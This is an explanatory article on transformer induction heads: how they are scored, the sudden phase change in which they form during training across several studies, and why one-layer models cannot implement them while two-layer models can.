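# How induction heads form during training, and why they form suddenly

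## What induction heads are and how their formation is measured

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It completes repeated sequences. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. A new model has no induction heads because its weights are random. In many models, several form within a short period early in training, and prediction from context improves sharply over the same period.

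Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, analyzed transformers with at most two layers to work out what each component computes. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They proposed that the heads might be responsible for most of what large models learn from their context. That proposal remains contested, but most later work on formation uses some version of the paper's definitions and scores.

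### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text.

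The loss measures the model's error. For a single token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when $p$ is one half, and about 10.8 when the model gives equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. A loss curve shows the average loss over many tokens as training proceeds.

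The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer usually has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs, because they had made little progress in understanding MLPs.

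Layers pass information to each other through the *residual stream*, which at each position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A head applies a matrix to the stream to get its input and adds its output back in, so later heads can use anything an earlier head wrote at that position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, while a head typically works with 64 or 128, so different heads can use different parts of it.

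An attention head has four weight matrices. From the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention that position $i$ pays to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

and the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$; to say that a head "attends to" a position means that the weight there is large. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what travels. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits, and the two can be analysed separately.

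### The induction circuit on one sentence

If each word is one token, the likely next token after "Clara Voss left early because Clara" is "Voss". A two-layer model can predict it as follows.

In the first layer a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before, and copies the identity of that token into the stream. Afterwards the stream holds this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
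|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Clara | Voss | left | early | because | Clara |
| Record of the token before | none | Clara | Voss | left | early | because |

At position 6, the induction head in the second layer builds its query from the current token, "Clara", and its keys from the bottom row of the table. Position 2 is the only earlier position with "Clara" in that row, so the head attends to position 2, where the token is "Voss". The value comes from the token row, so the head copies "Voss" to position 6 and writes it into the residual stream in a form that raises the logit of "Voss".

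If the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head has nothing to match. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the induction heads then attended to a special marker at the start of the text and contributed nothing. The mechanism also doesn't depend on what the tokens are. The heads worked just as well on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which would never have appeared in the model's training data.

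Why does this take two heads? The attention score between positions 6 and 2 depends on the two stream vectors $x_6$ and $x_2$ and on nothing else. In the first layer $x_2$ contains "Voss" but no trace of the word to its left. A first-layer head could still attend from "Clara" to "Voss" if the training data had made that pairing plausible, and Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models full of such stored associations, which they call skip-trigrams (an earlier token, the current token, and a likely next token). For a surname the model has never seen next to "Clara", this is no help. (Later proofs give the argument a strict form.)

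The previous-token head fixes the problem by changing $x_2$. Write $e(t_j)$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $M$ for the matrix $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. After the first layer, leaving out other heads,

$$x_j = e(t_j) + M\,e(t_{j-1}),$$

so the score that the induction head computes from position $i$ to position $j$ contains the term

$$e(t_i)^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K M \; e(t_{j-1}).$$

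If the matrix in the middle behaves roughly like an identity matrix on token embeddings, this term is large exactly when the current token equals the token *before* position $j$. This requires training to bring $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $M$, which belong to two different heads, into agreement. Much of the later theory about sudden formation depends on this requirement.

Two heads *compose* when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a teaching page, distinguishes three kinds of composition by the matrix through which the later head reads the earlier one's output: Q-composition through $W_Q$, K-composition through $W_K$, and V-composition through $W_V$. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves. The circuit above uses K-composition.

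The two-layer models that have been tested mostly fit this account. Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token, with several second-layer heads drawing on it. They later corrected one of their diagrams after finding a bug in a software library. The corrected diagram still showed the K-composition with that head, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account more precisely in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the change in loss with that from removing the head. Replacing the first head's attention with perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to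 exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10%. This left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

Some of the remainder may come from how heads choose among several matches. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred more than once, some induction heads prefer the most recent successor, others prefer the first, and some use the tokens before the match to pick the predictive one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, from Northeastern University, distinguishes heads that copy token by token from a second kind of induction that copies at the level of meaning.

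### The second version, in GPT-2

Different mechanisms can produce the same induction behaviour. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, so the residual stream contains each token's position as well as its identity, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism.

In the example sentence, an earlier head at position 6 would attend to the previous copy of the same token, "Clara" at position 1, and copy that token's *position* into the stream at 6. The induction head's query matrix would then shift this position forward by one, producing a query that matches the key at position 2. The remaining steps are the same as before, with the head copying "Voss" and raising its logit. In a discussion of heads that attend by position, Elhage and colleagues point out that if the position vectors are sinusoidal, moving by a fixed number of places is a rotation,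 which a matrix can perform.

This version uses Q-composition and no previous-token head. The useful information is stored at the second "Clara" rather than at "Voss". The post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three suitable first heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer, which put almost all their attention on earlier copies of the current token. These heads supply the first half of the mechanism, but their existence does not prove that an induction head uses it. The mechanism needs position information in the residual stream, so it cannot work in models with rotary attention, which uses position only when comparing queries with keys, or in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, which also kept position out of the stream. Studies that track formation through previous-token heads therefore track only the first version.

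### Scores for single heads

Because the mechanism varies, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). On ordinary text, a head might attend to "Voss" merely because surnames tend to follow first names, and random tokens rule out that explanation.

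The **prefix-matching score** puts a number on the first property. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a random sequence of $N$ tokens followed by an exact repeat, and compute

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-N+1}.$$

$N$ is usually 50, but smaller for models with short contexts. With $N = 50$, the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, so the score measures the attention from position 60 to position 11. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current position would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues instead used 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten sequences, so scores from different studies are not strictly comparable, especially for heads that divide their attention among several earlier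 copies.

For the **copying score**, let $\ell_t$ be the amount that the head's output adds directly to the logit of token $t$, and $\bar\ell$ the mean of these amounts over the vocabulary. Only increases above the mean count:

$$r_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t - \bar\ell), \qquad \text{copying} = \frac{r_B}{\sum_{t} r_t},$$

where B is the attended token and the sum runs over the tokens in the test sequence. Olsson and colleagues then rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1. Aoyama and colleagues use a close relative, which they call *logit attribution*, with B as the token that ought to come next. Both versions ignore whatever later layers do with the head's output, and this can mislead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying; Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers finish its work.

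The two scores disagree in other cases. In their models above 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which attend to the right position but lower the logit of the token there. A study that reports only prefix matching would count these as induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues report mainly prefix matching, having found that it correlates highly with logit attribution in their own models.

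Another score is computed from the weights. It takes the matching matrix from the K-composition term above, scales each earlier head's contribution by how strongly that head attends to the previous token, and sums the eigenvalues. A large positive sum indicates that the matrix pairs tokens with themselves. In small attention-only models, this score agrees well with the prefix-matching score. Because it is built from the K-composition term, it misses the GPT-2 version of induction heads.

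### Scores for whole models

The simplest test of the whole model is **accuracy on repeated random tokens**: over the second copy of the sequence, the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is correct,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{x}_i = x_i\},$$

with $\hat{x}_i$ the token that the model ranks first given everything before position $i$. (Nothing signals that the repeat is about to start, so even a perfect model should be expected to miss the first token.) A variant averages the rank of the correct token instead.

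The choice between these two affects when formation seems to happen. Aoyama and colleagues tracked accuracy, prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank in a 125-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy changed slightly later than the others, because a model can move the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without becoming more accurate. Some of the delay in an accuracy curve, and perhaps some of its abruptness, therefore comes from the measure itself.

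**In-context learning**, the broader ability that these heads are thought to support, is the use of information in the current input to improve predictions. *In-weights learning* instead uses associations stored in the weights during training. A model uses in-weights learning when it continues "Barack" with "Obama" at the very start of a text, and in-context learning when it continues the second "Clara" with "Voss".

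Researchers measure in-context learning in at least two ways. One became well known with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model: put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and count correct answers to a new case (few-shot learning). Olsson and colleagues chose the other, which compares the loss late in a text with the loss early in it. Their **in-context learning score** is

$$\text{ICL score} = \overline{L}_{500} - \overline{L}_{50},$$

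the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. A model that benefits from context has the lower loss at 500, so the score is negative, and people usually quote its size. In models of two or more layers that size went from under 0.15 nats before the phase change to about 0.4 after it.

Since the loss is a logarithm, a difference in nats corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A difference of 0.4 nats is a ratio of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so after the phase change the correct token gets on (geometric) average about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gets at position 50, for example 30% instead of 20%. The earlier figure of 0.15 nats corresponds to a ratio of less than 1.2.

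Because the score is a difference between two losses, it has some odd properties. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both end up near 0.4, although the large model predicts far better at every position. Most of its advantage already exists within the first ten tokens, so it cancels out in the subtraction. The score can also stay constant while the model improves, since the loss at token 50 keeps falling during training. And when Olsson and colleagues removed heads that were *not* induction heads, the measured in-context learning often went up. Their explanation is that a model made worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. They also tried positions other than 50 and 500 and reached the same conclusions.

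Few-shot learning and the loss-based in-context learning score may depend on different heads. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that a different set of heads, called "function vector heads", performs few-shot learning. Finding that induction heads and the loss-based score rise together is therefore weaker evidence about few-shot learning than it may seem.

### Dating the change

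Researchers track formation by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and computing the scores on each. Olsson and colleagues identified the period of change by how fast the in-context learning score was moving, which dates a change in the model's behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues fit a line with bends to the best head's prefix-matching curve and take the first bend as the moment of emergence, which dates a change in one component. Neither method can date the change more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows.

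Olsson and colleagues use *phase change* for the short period of training in which they observe induction heads forming and prediction from context improving sharply. They offer the melting of ice as a possible analogy. In the strict sense used in statistical physics, a *phase transition* is a non-smooth change in a system's most probable state as some parameter varies, and a steeply rising curve does not establish one. Many papers ignore the difference, including one by Aoyama and colleagues, who state that they use the two terms interchangeably.

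## The phase change as observed in language models

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, first noticed the phase change as a small bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He looked for the predictions that had changed most over the bump and connected them with in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues, including Olah, then looked for the same event in 34 models.

### The 34 models

Twelve of the models are small, with one to six layers. Six have only attention layers, and six also have MLPs. The group trained each model on about 10 billion tokens over 10,000 steps. They saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens, for a total of 200 snapshots per small model.

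Six larger models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their snapshots are much sparser, taken at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling up to 131,072, with one or two more at the end. That makes 15 snapshots per model, except for the largest, which has 14. The rest of the 34 models are a second set of small models trained only on internet books, and a few models with a changed attention rule, plus their controls.

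Besides the in-context learning score and each head's prefix-matching score, the group computed a measure that doesn't rely on any assumptions about induction. They took 10,000 texts, picked one token at random in each, and recorded every snapshot's loss on those tokens. Each snapshot becomes a point with 10,000 coordinates, and a training run becomes a path. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduces the path to two dimensions so it can be plotted. Two models with different weights are represented by the same point if they make the same predictions.

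### What happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

In every model with at least two layers, four things happen in this window. The size of the in-context learning score rises to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Several heads acquire high prefix-matching scores. The loss curve has a bump, the only place in training where it stops flattening and gets steeper. The path of per-token losses also turns sharply.

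One-layer models show none of these changes. Among the small models, the loss curves of those with more than one layer first diverge from the one-layer curve during this window. Before then, the extra layers had hardly lowered the loss.

A change that produces a visible bump in the loss must have affected many predictions at once, because the loss averages over all kinds of tokens. A new skill such as arithmetic affects so few of them that its arrival would not show. The change also affects how the loss varies with position in the text. Before the window, the loss stops improving at around the 50th token, so additional context barely helps. Afterwards, it keeps falling well beyond that point.

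To see which predictions had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots from the start and end of the window on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences were at repeated tokens. The name "Dursleys" takes several tokens, and the model became much better at predicting its last piece, "leys", once the name had already occurred. But it became *worse* at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" and the model now expected it again. This error is more informative than the improvements. Many kinds of learning would make repeated names easier, but a model that copies what came next last time should make exactly this mistake. (It is one paragraph, which the group offer as an illustration only.)

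There is also causal evidence for the small models. The group removed individual heads at successive snapshots, more than 50,000 times in all. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because a head can affect the prediction through the MLPs that read its output. The group didn't run these tests on the six large models because of the cost.

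The heads form at different depths in different models. In the attention-only models they form in the last layer, and in the five- and six-layer models with MLPs they form mostly in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half of the network.

### What Olsson and colleagues could not explain

The in-context learning score ends up nearly the same at every model size. The models still differed only slightly when Olsson and colleagues measured from various earlier positions to the last token of the context, number 8,192. This is puzzling because a large model already has a lower loss early in the context, so further improvement should be harder, yet its loss falls by about the same amount. The researchers had no explanation for why a large model's greater ability should offset this greater difficulty so closely.

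The ranking of the large models by how fast their loss is falling also reverses at the phase change. The group's two descriptions of the direction contradict each other, so the reversal is safer to report than its direction. One six-layer attention-only model developed an unusual head in the second half of training. It was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

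### What the design leaves open

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in their main text, but at 1 to 3 billion in their technical description of the small models. They don't explain the difference.

In the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, increased gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This warm-up overlaps with the phase change if the phase change starts at 1 billion tokens, but not if it starts at 2.5 billion. The one-layer models had the same warm-up but no phase change, so the warm-up can't be the whole cause, though it may still affect when the phase change starts. The other scheduled change, a cut in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, affected the loss curves only slightly.

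Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order. An unusual stretch of data could therefore have caused the phase change in all of them at once. This is less likely because the models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way. More recent work also gives some reassurance about relying on single runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports a 2025 finding by van der Wal and colleagues that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across random seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

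The evidence from the large models is weaker. Their snapshots fall at 2.15 billion tokens and then, in all but the two largest models, at 4.3 billion, so only one lies inside the phase-change window. Two events a billion tokens apart would look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues concede that, with 15 points in time, it is less surprising for the changes to coincide.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" takes most seriously the objection that a common cause might produce both the heads and the better predictions. The phase change may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then be one of several products, and a large model, with many more heads, might form other useful combinations at the same time. When the paper changes the attention rule so that a single layer can do what normally takes two, induction heads and in-context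 learning shift together. This is evidence that the two are linked, but it can't show that induction heads account for all of the improvement in a large model.

### Other models, other dates

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens was specific to Anthropic's training set-up. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) placed the phase change at 64 million tokens in small GPT-2-style models they trained themselves, and at 2 billion in Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints. They dated it to the first checkpoint at which a score passed a fixed threshold.

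Much of the spread comes from batch size, the amount of text behind each weight update. When Aoyama and Wilcox changed the batch size, the date in tokens changed too, because the number of updates matters as well as the number of tokens. Pythia sees about 2.1 million tokens per step and so reaches 2 billion after roughly 1,000 steps. Olsson's small models saw about 1 million per step, which puts their earlier date of 1 to 3 billion tokens at 1,000 to 3,000 steps. (Later work has turned the relation into a formula.)

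Aoyama and Wilcox wanted these dates because of a puzzle in psycholinguistics. People read less expected words more slowly, so a language model's probabilities help predict reading times. Researchers measure how much they help by fitting two regressions to the reading times, one with the model's surprisal $-\log p$ for each word and one without, and taking the difference in log-likelihood. This difference grows early in training, peaks, and then levels off or declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler had found the peak at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of every size, and had suggested that the amount of training text determined when it occurred.

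Aoyama and Wilcox instead suspected that the phase change caused the peak. They could separate the two explanations because their models went through the phase change at very different token counts. The peak moved with the phase change in three of four collections of reading times. The peak is measured against human reading times, so it is a sign of the phase change that doesn't depend on any score for attention heads.

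It's less clear that induction heads are responsible for the decline in fit to reading times. Aoyama and Wilcox defined the phase change by two kinds of specialised head, induction heads and heads whose strongest attention links a word to its grammatical parent. A model without attention layers showed no decline, but a one-layer model did, even though one layer can't form induction heads. Removing heads one at a time gave mixed results. Removing heads with high prefix-matching scores improved the fit to one collection of reading times in the 70-million-parameter Pythia after 2 billion tokens of training, but mostly worsened the fit in the GPT-2-style models. Regularisation, a penalty added during training, did soften the decline when used to keep specialised heads from forming. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the harm comes from what the model learns after the phase change, rather than from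 the attention patterns the phase change creates.

### Induction heads and attention to the first token

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, June 2026), a preprint with no known peer review, reports when these circuits formed in three larger public models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through 8 of 64 alternative blocks. OLMo 1B and OLMoE share a training corpus, which differs from Pythia's.

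Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model. The test sequences contain a random pair A B among filler tokens and end with a second A. A head's score is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention elsewhere, and a score of 50 marks a strong induction head. Pythia had at least three such heads by about 6 billion tokens of training, OLMo by 23 billion, and OLMoE by 20 billion.

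Xu incorrectly describes the models in Anthropic's 2022 study as having at most 100 million parameters; four of the six large models were bigger. Xu adds public models with different data and architectures, but not a new scale.

The OLMo date is uncertain. Xu puts OLMo's first strong head at 2 billion tokens in one table and at about 10 billion elsewhere. The count of three strong heads at 23 billion tokens is also hard to reconcile with the statements that one of the final three passed the threshold only at the end of training and that no head dropped out along the way.

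Xu is mainly interested in how these dates compare with those of another attention pattern. In many fully trained language models, most heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a head an attention sink. Both patterns arise during training, and Xu thinks people sometimes treat them as one event.

In OLMo, no head was a sink at 52 billion tokens, 7% were at 117 billion, and 70% were at 264 billion. In OLMoE the share rose more slowly, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 51% at 419 billion and 76% at the end of training. If we date the sinks to the point when half of all heads qualify, they formed about 11 times later than the induction heads in OLMo and 21 times later in OLMoE. Sinks never formed in the first two layers of any model.

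However, the size of the gap depends on the milestone. A tenth of OLMoE's heads were already sinks at 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count at which its induction heads formed. In Pythia, a tenth were sinks at the 6-billion-token checkpoint where the three strong induction heads appeared. So sinks clearly spread to most heads later, but only OLMo's figures show a wide gap between the start of that spread and the formation of induction heads.

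The date for previous-token heads needs similar care. Xu's milestone for them is the point at which the model has thirty such heads, which OLMo reaches at 117 billion tokens, long after the induction heads. An induction circuit needs only one, so this late date is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads.

### How abrupt is it?

The table gives each date together with the last checkpoint before it.

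| Study | Model | Reported date (tokens) | Checkpoint before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models | 1–3 or 2.5–5 billion | About 50 million tokens earlier |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Small GPT-2-style models | 64 million | 32 million |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia | 2 billion | About 1 billion |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion |
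| Xu | OLMoE | 20 billion | None public |

The last row is only an upper bound, because OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains at least five strong induction heads. OLMo's first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens.

To estimate how high a head might score by chance, Xu also measured Pythia at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. At least one head already scored 125, far above the threshold of 50. Pythia's first strong induction head had therefore formed by about 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Aoyama and Wilcox. The later date of 6 billion partly reflects the choice of checkpoints.

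Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look sudden. Xu calls the spread of sinks in OLMo a sharp transition because it happens between two neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training run.

Anthropic's small models are the best test of the phase change, since dozens of their snapshots fall within the window. Those snapshots show that the change is real but takes 2 to 2.5 billion tokens, or 20 to 25% of the 10-billion-token run. It stands out because the in-context learning score changes little before or after it. In the large models, which trained for much longer, the same window is only 1 to 2% of training.

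A measure such as accuracy can make a change look more abrupt than it is. Barez and colleagues review a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that this effect accounts for reports of sudden new abilities in language models. The effect can't explain the bump in the loss, because the loss has no cut-off between right and wrong answers.

The prefix-matching score also has no cut-off, but it does pass through a softmax. Suppose a head's attention score for the correct position is higher by $s$ than its scores for 59 other positions, which are all equal. Its attention to the correct position is then

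$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+59}.$$

As $s$ increases from 0 to 8 in steps of 2, the attention rises from 2% to 11%, 48%, 87% and 98%. If the weights changed steadily, the attention would therefore rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off. A threshold, like those used by Xu and by Aoyama and Wilcox, reduces that curve to a single point in training.

Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction gradually, and the model's behaviour changed sharply only because of their combined effect.

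Xu looked for changes inside heads before their induction scores rose. The measure is the participation ratio, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a head's output varies across the 2,000 test sequences. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, then

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

An output that varies equally in 27 directions has a ratio of 27. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, the output changed well before the induction pattern appeared. Its ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head's induction score was only 0.2. The score was 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the series.

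The participation ratio doesn't predict what the head will become, though. It also rises in heads that turn into attention sinks, and in this head it fell back to 13 at 1.1 billion tokens before rising again. Xu reports the same early rise in all ten final induction heads sampled across the three models, but chose those heads because they were already known to become induction heads. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such early signs come from working backwards from a finished mechanism through saved checkpoints. Forecasting would require picking out the future induction heads at 0.54 billion tokens from all the other heads whose ratio was rising.

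## Architectures in which induction heads form, form late or never form

The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never went through the phase change, so an architecture can prevent induction heads from forming at all. Smaller changes to the architecture can make them form earlier or later. Comparing these cases helps to identify what must happen in an ordinary model before induction heads form.

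### Why one layer falls short

The attention score that a first-layer head gives to "Voss" doesn't depend on the word before it, so no single first-layer head can do induction. A one-layer model might still recover the answer indirectly, using several heads followed by an MLP.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a lower bound on the size of a one-layer model that can solve the task. In their version, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They measure size by the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits used for each number. To solve the task on every sequence of length $n$, a one-layer model needs an $hmp$ at least proportional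 to $n$, even if the vocabulary has only three tokens.

The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in her string. Her message needs at least $k$ bits, because if it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong.

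Suppose now that a small one-layer model solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their puzzle. They imagine a sequence of $2k+1$ tokens with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except that he puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the sequence is

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;0\;\mathbf{0}\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;?$$

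with Alice's bits in bold. The last token is a question mark, and the earlier question mark came just before Alice's third bit, so the correct induction output is that bit.

Neither of them has the whole sequence, but they can still compute the model's output together. Write $s_j$ for the attention score that the last position gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ for the value there. The output of a head at the last position is

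$$\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Alice}} e^{s_j} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Bob}} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Alice}} e^{s_j} \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Bob}} e^{s_j}}.$$

With one layer, $s_j$ and $v_j$ depend only on position $j$, the token there and the final question mark, which both of them know about. Alice can therefore compute her two sums alone. For each head she sends Bob her weighted average of the values, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight, all rounded to a few times $p$ bits. The whole message takes $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Bob adds his own sums and reads off the answer. Since the message must have at least $k$ bits,

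$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C} \;=\; \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The method doesn't work for two layers. After a previous-token head has run, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains the token that Bob put just before it, so Alice can't compute her sums without knowing that token. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and only about $\log n$ bits of precision, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the sequence length. This is why Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer model "exponentially larger".

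The theorem describes how size must grow with sequence length in one-layer models that are right on every possible sequence. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, each working with 64 dimensions. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ for one of its layers is about 12,000, while the bound for its context of 1,024 tokens is at most about 500. A one-layer model of that width could satisfy the inequality and still not do induction, so the simple argument about attention scores better explains why real one-layer models don't learn it. Sanford and colleagues also point to 2023 experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

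### What two layers can represent

Two layers with one head each are enough for ordinary induction, even without MLPs. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves this using a first layer that needs only relative position and a second that needs only to compare tokens. The previous-token head and induction head of trained models divide the work in the same way.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to longer patterns. It considers Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. To predict well without knowing those probabilities, a model should find every earlier place where the last $k$ tokens occurred and count what came next. For $k=1$ this is induction with counting. The paper's construction needs two layers with one head each for any $k$, whereas earlier constructions needed either three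 layers or a number of heads that grew with $k$.

Take $k=2$. At each position $n$, the first-layer head gives three quarters of its attention to the token two places back and one quarter to the token one place back. Writing $e(x)$ for the embedding of a token, the result is

$$v_n = \tfrac34\, e(x_{n-2}) + \tfrac14\, e(x_{n-1}).$$

The unequal weights record the order, so "Clara Voss" and "Voss Clara" give different vectors. The second-layer head must compare these records with the last two tokens *including* the current one, which would be

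$$u_n = \tfrac34\, e(x_{n-1}) + \tfrac14\, e(x_n).$$

In this construction, the MLP between the layers computes $u_n$ from $v_n$, whereas earlier constructions used a separate head. The oldest of the $k$ tokens always carries more than two thirds of the weight, so the MLP can identify it with a threshold. The MLP subtracts that token, adds the current one and rescales. The second-layer head then gives its highest score to positions where the two records match exactly.

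This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A two-layer model trained on chains of order 3 did develop first-layer attention like the construction's, rising over the three previous positions and dropping to zero beyond them. The proof about training covers only chains of order 1 and a much simplified model. In that model, the MLP is correct from the start, and training adjusts only the first layer's position weights and then a single number that sets the strength of the second layer.

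For tasks of this kind, a two-layer model can therefore represent everything essential that a forty-layer model can. If models with two or more layers form induction heads at different times, the cause is probably a difference in how easily training finds the circuit.

### Giving one layer the missing information

If the missing ingredient is the identity of the previous token, supplying it directly should let a one-layer model do induction. Olsson and colleagues tried this with what they call a "smeared key" architecture. In an ordinary head $h$, the key $k_j^h$ at position $j$ depends only on the residual stream at that position. In the changed model, the head uses

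$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}^h,$$

where $\alpha^h$ is one extra trainable number per head and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is one half, the key at "Voss" is half the key for "Voss" and half the key for "Clara". A query built from the second "Clara" then matches it. The value still comes from "Voss" alone, so the head copies the right word. (The change also defeats the argument with Alice and Bob, since the keys at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's tokens.)

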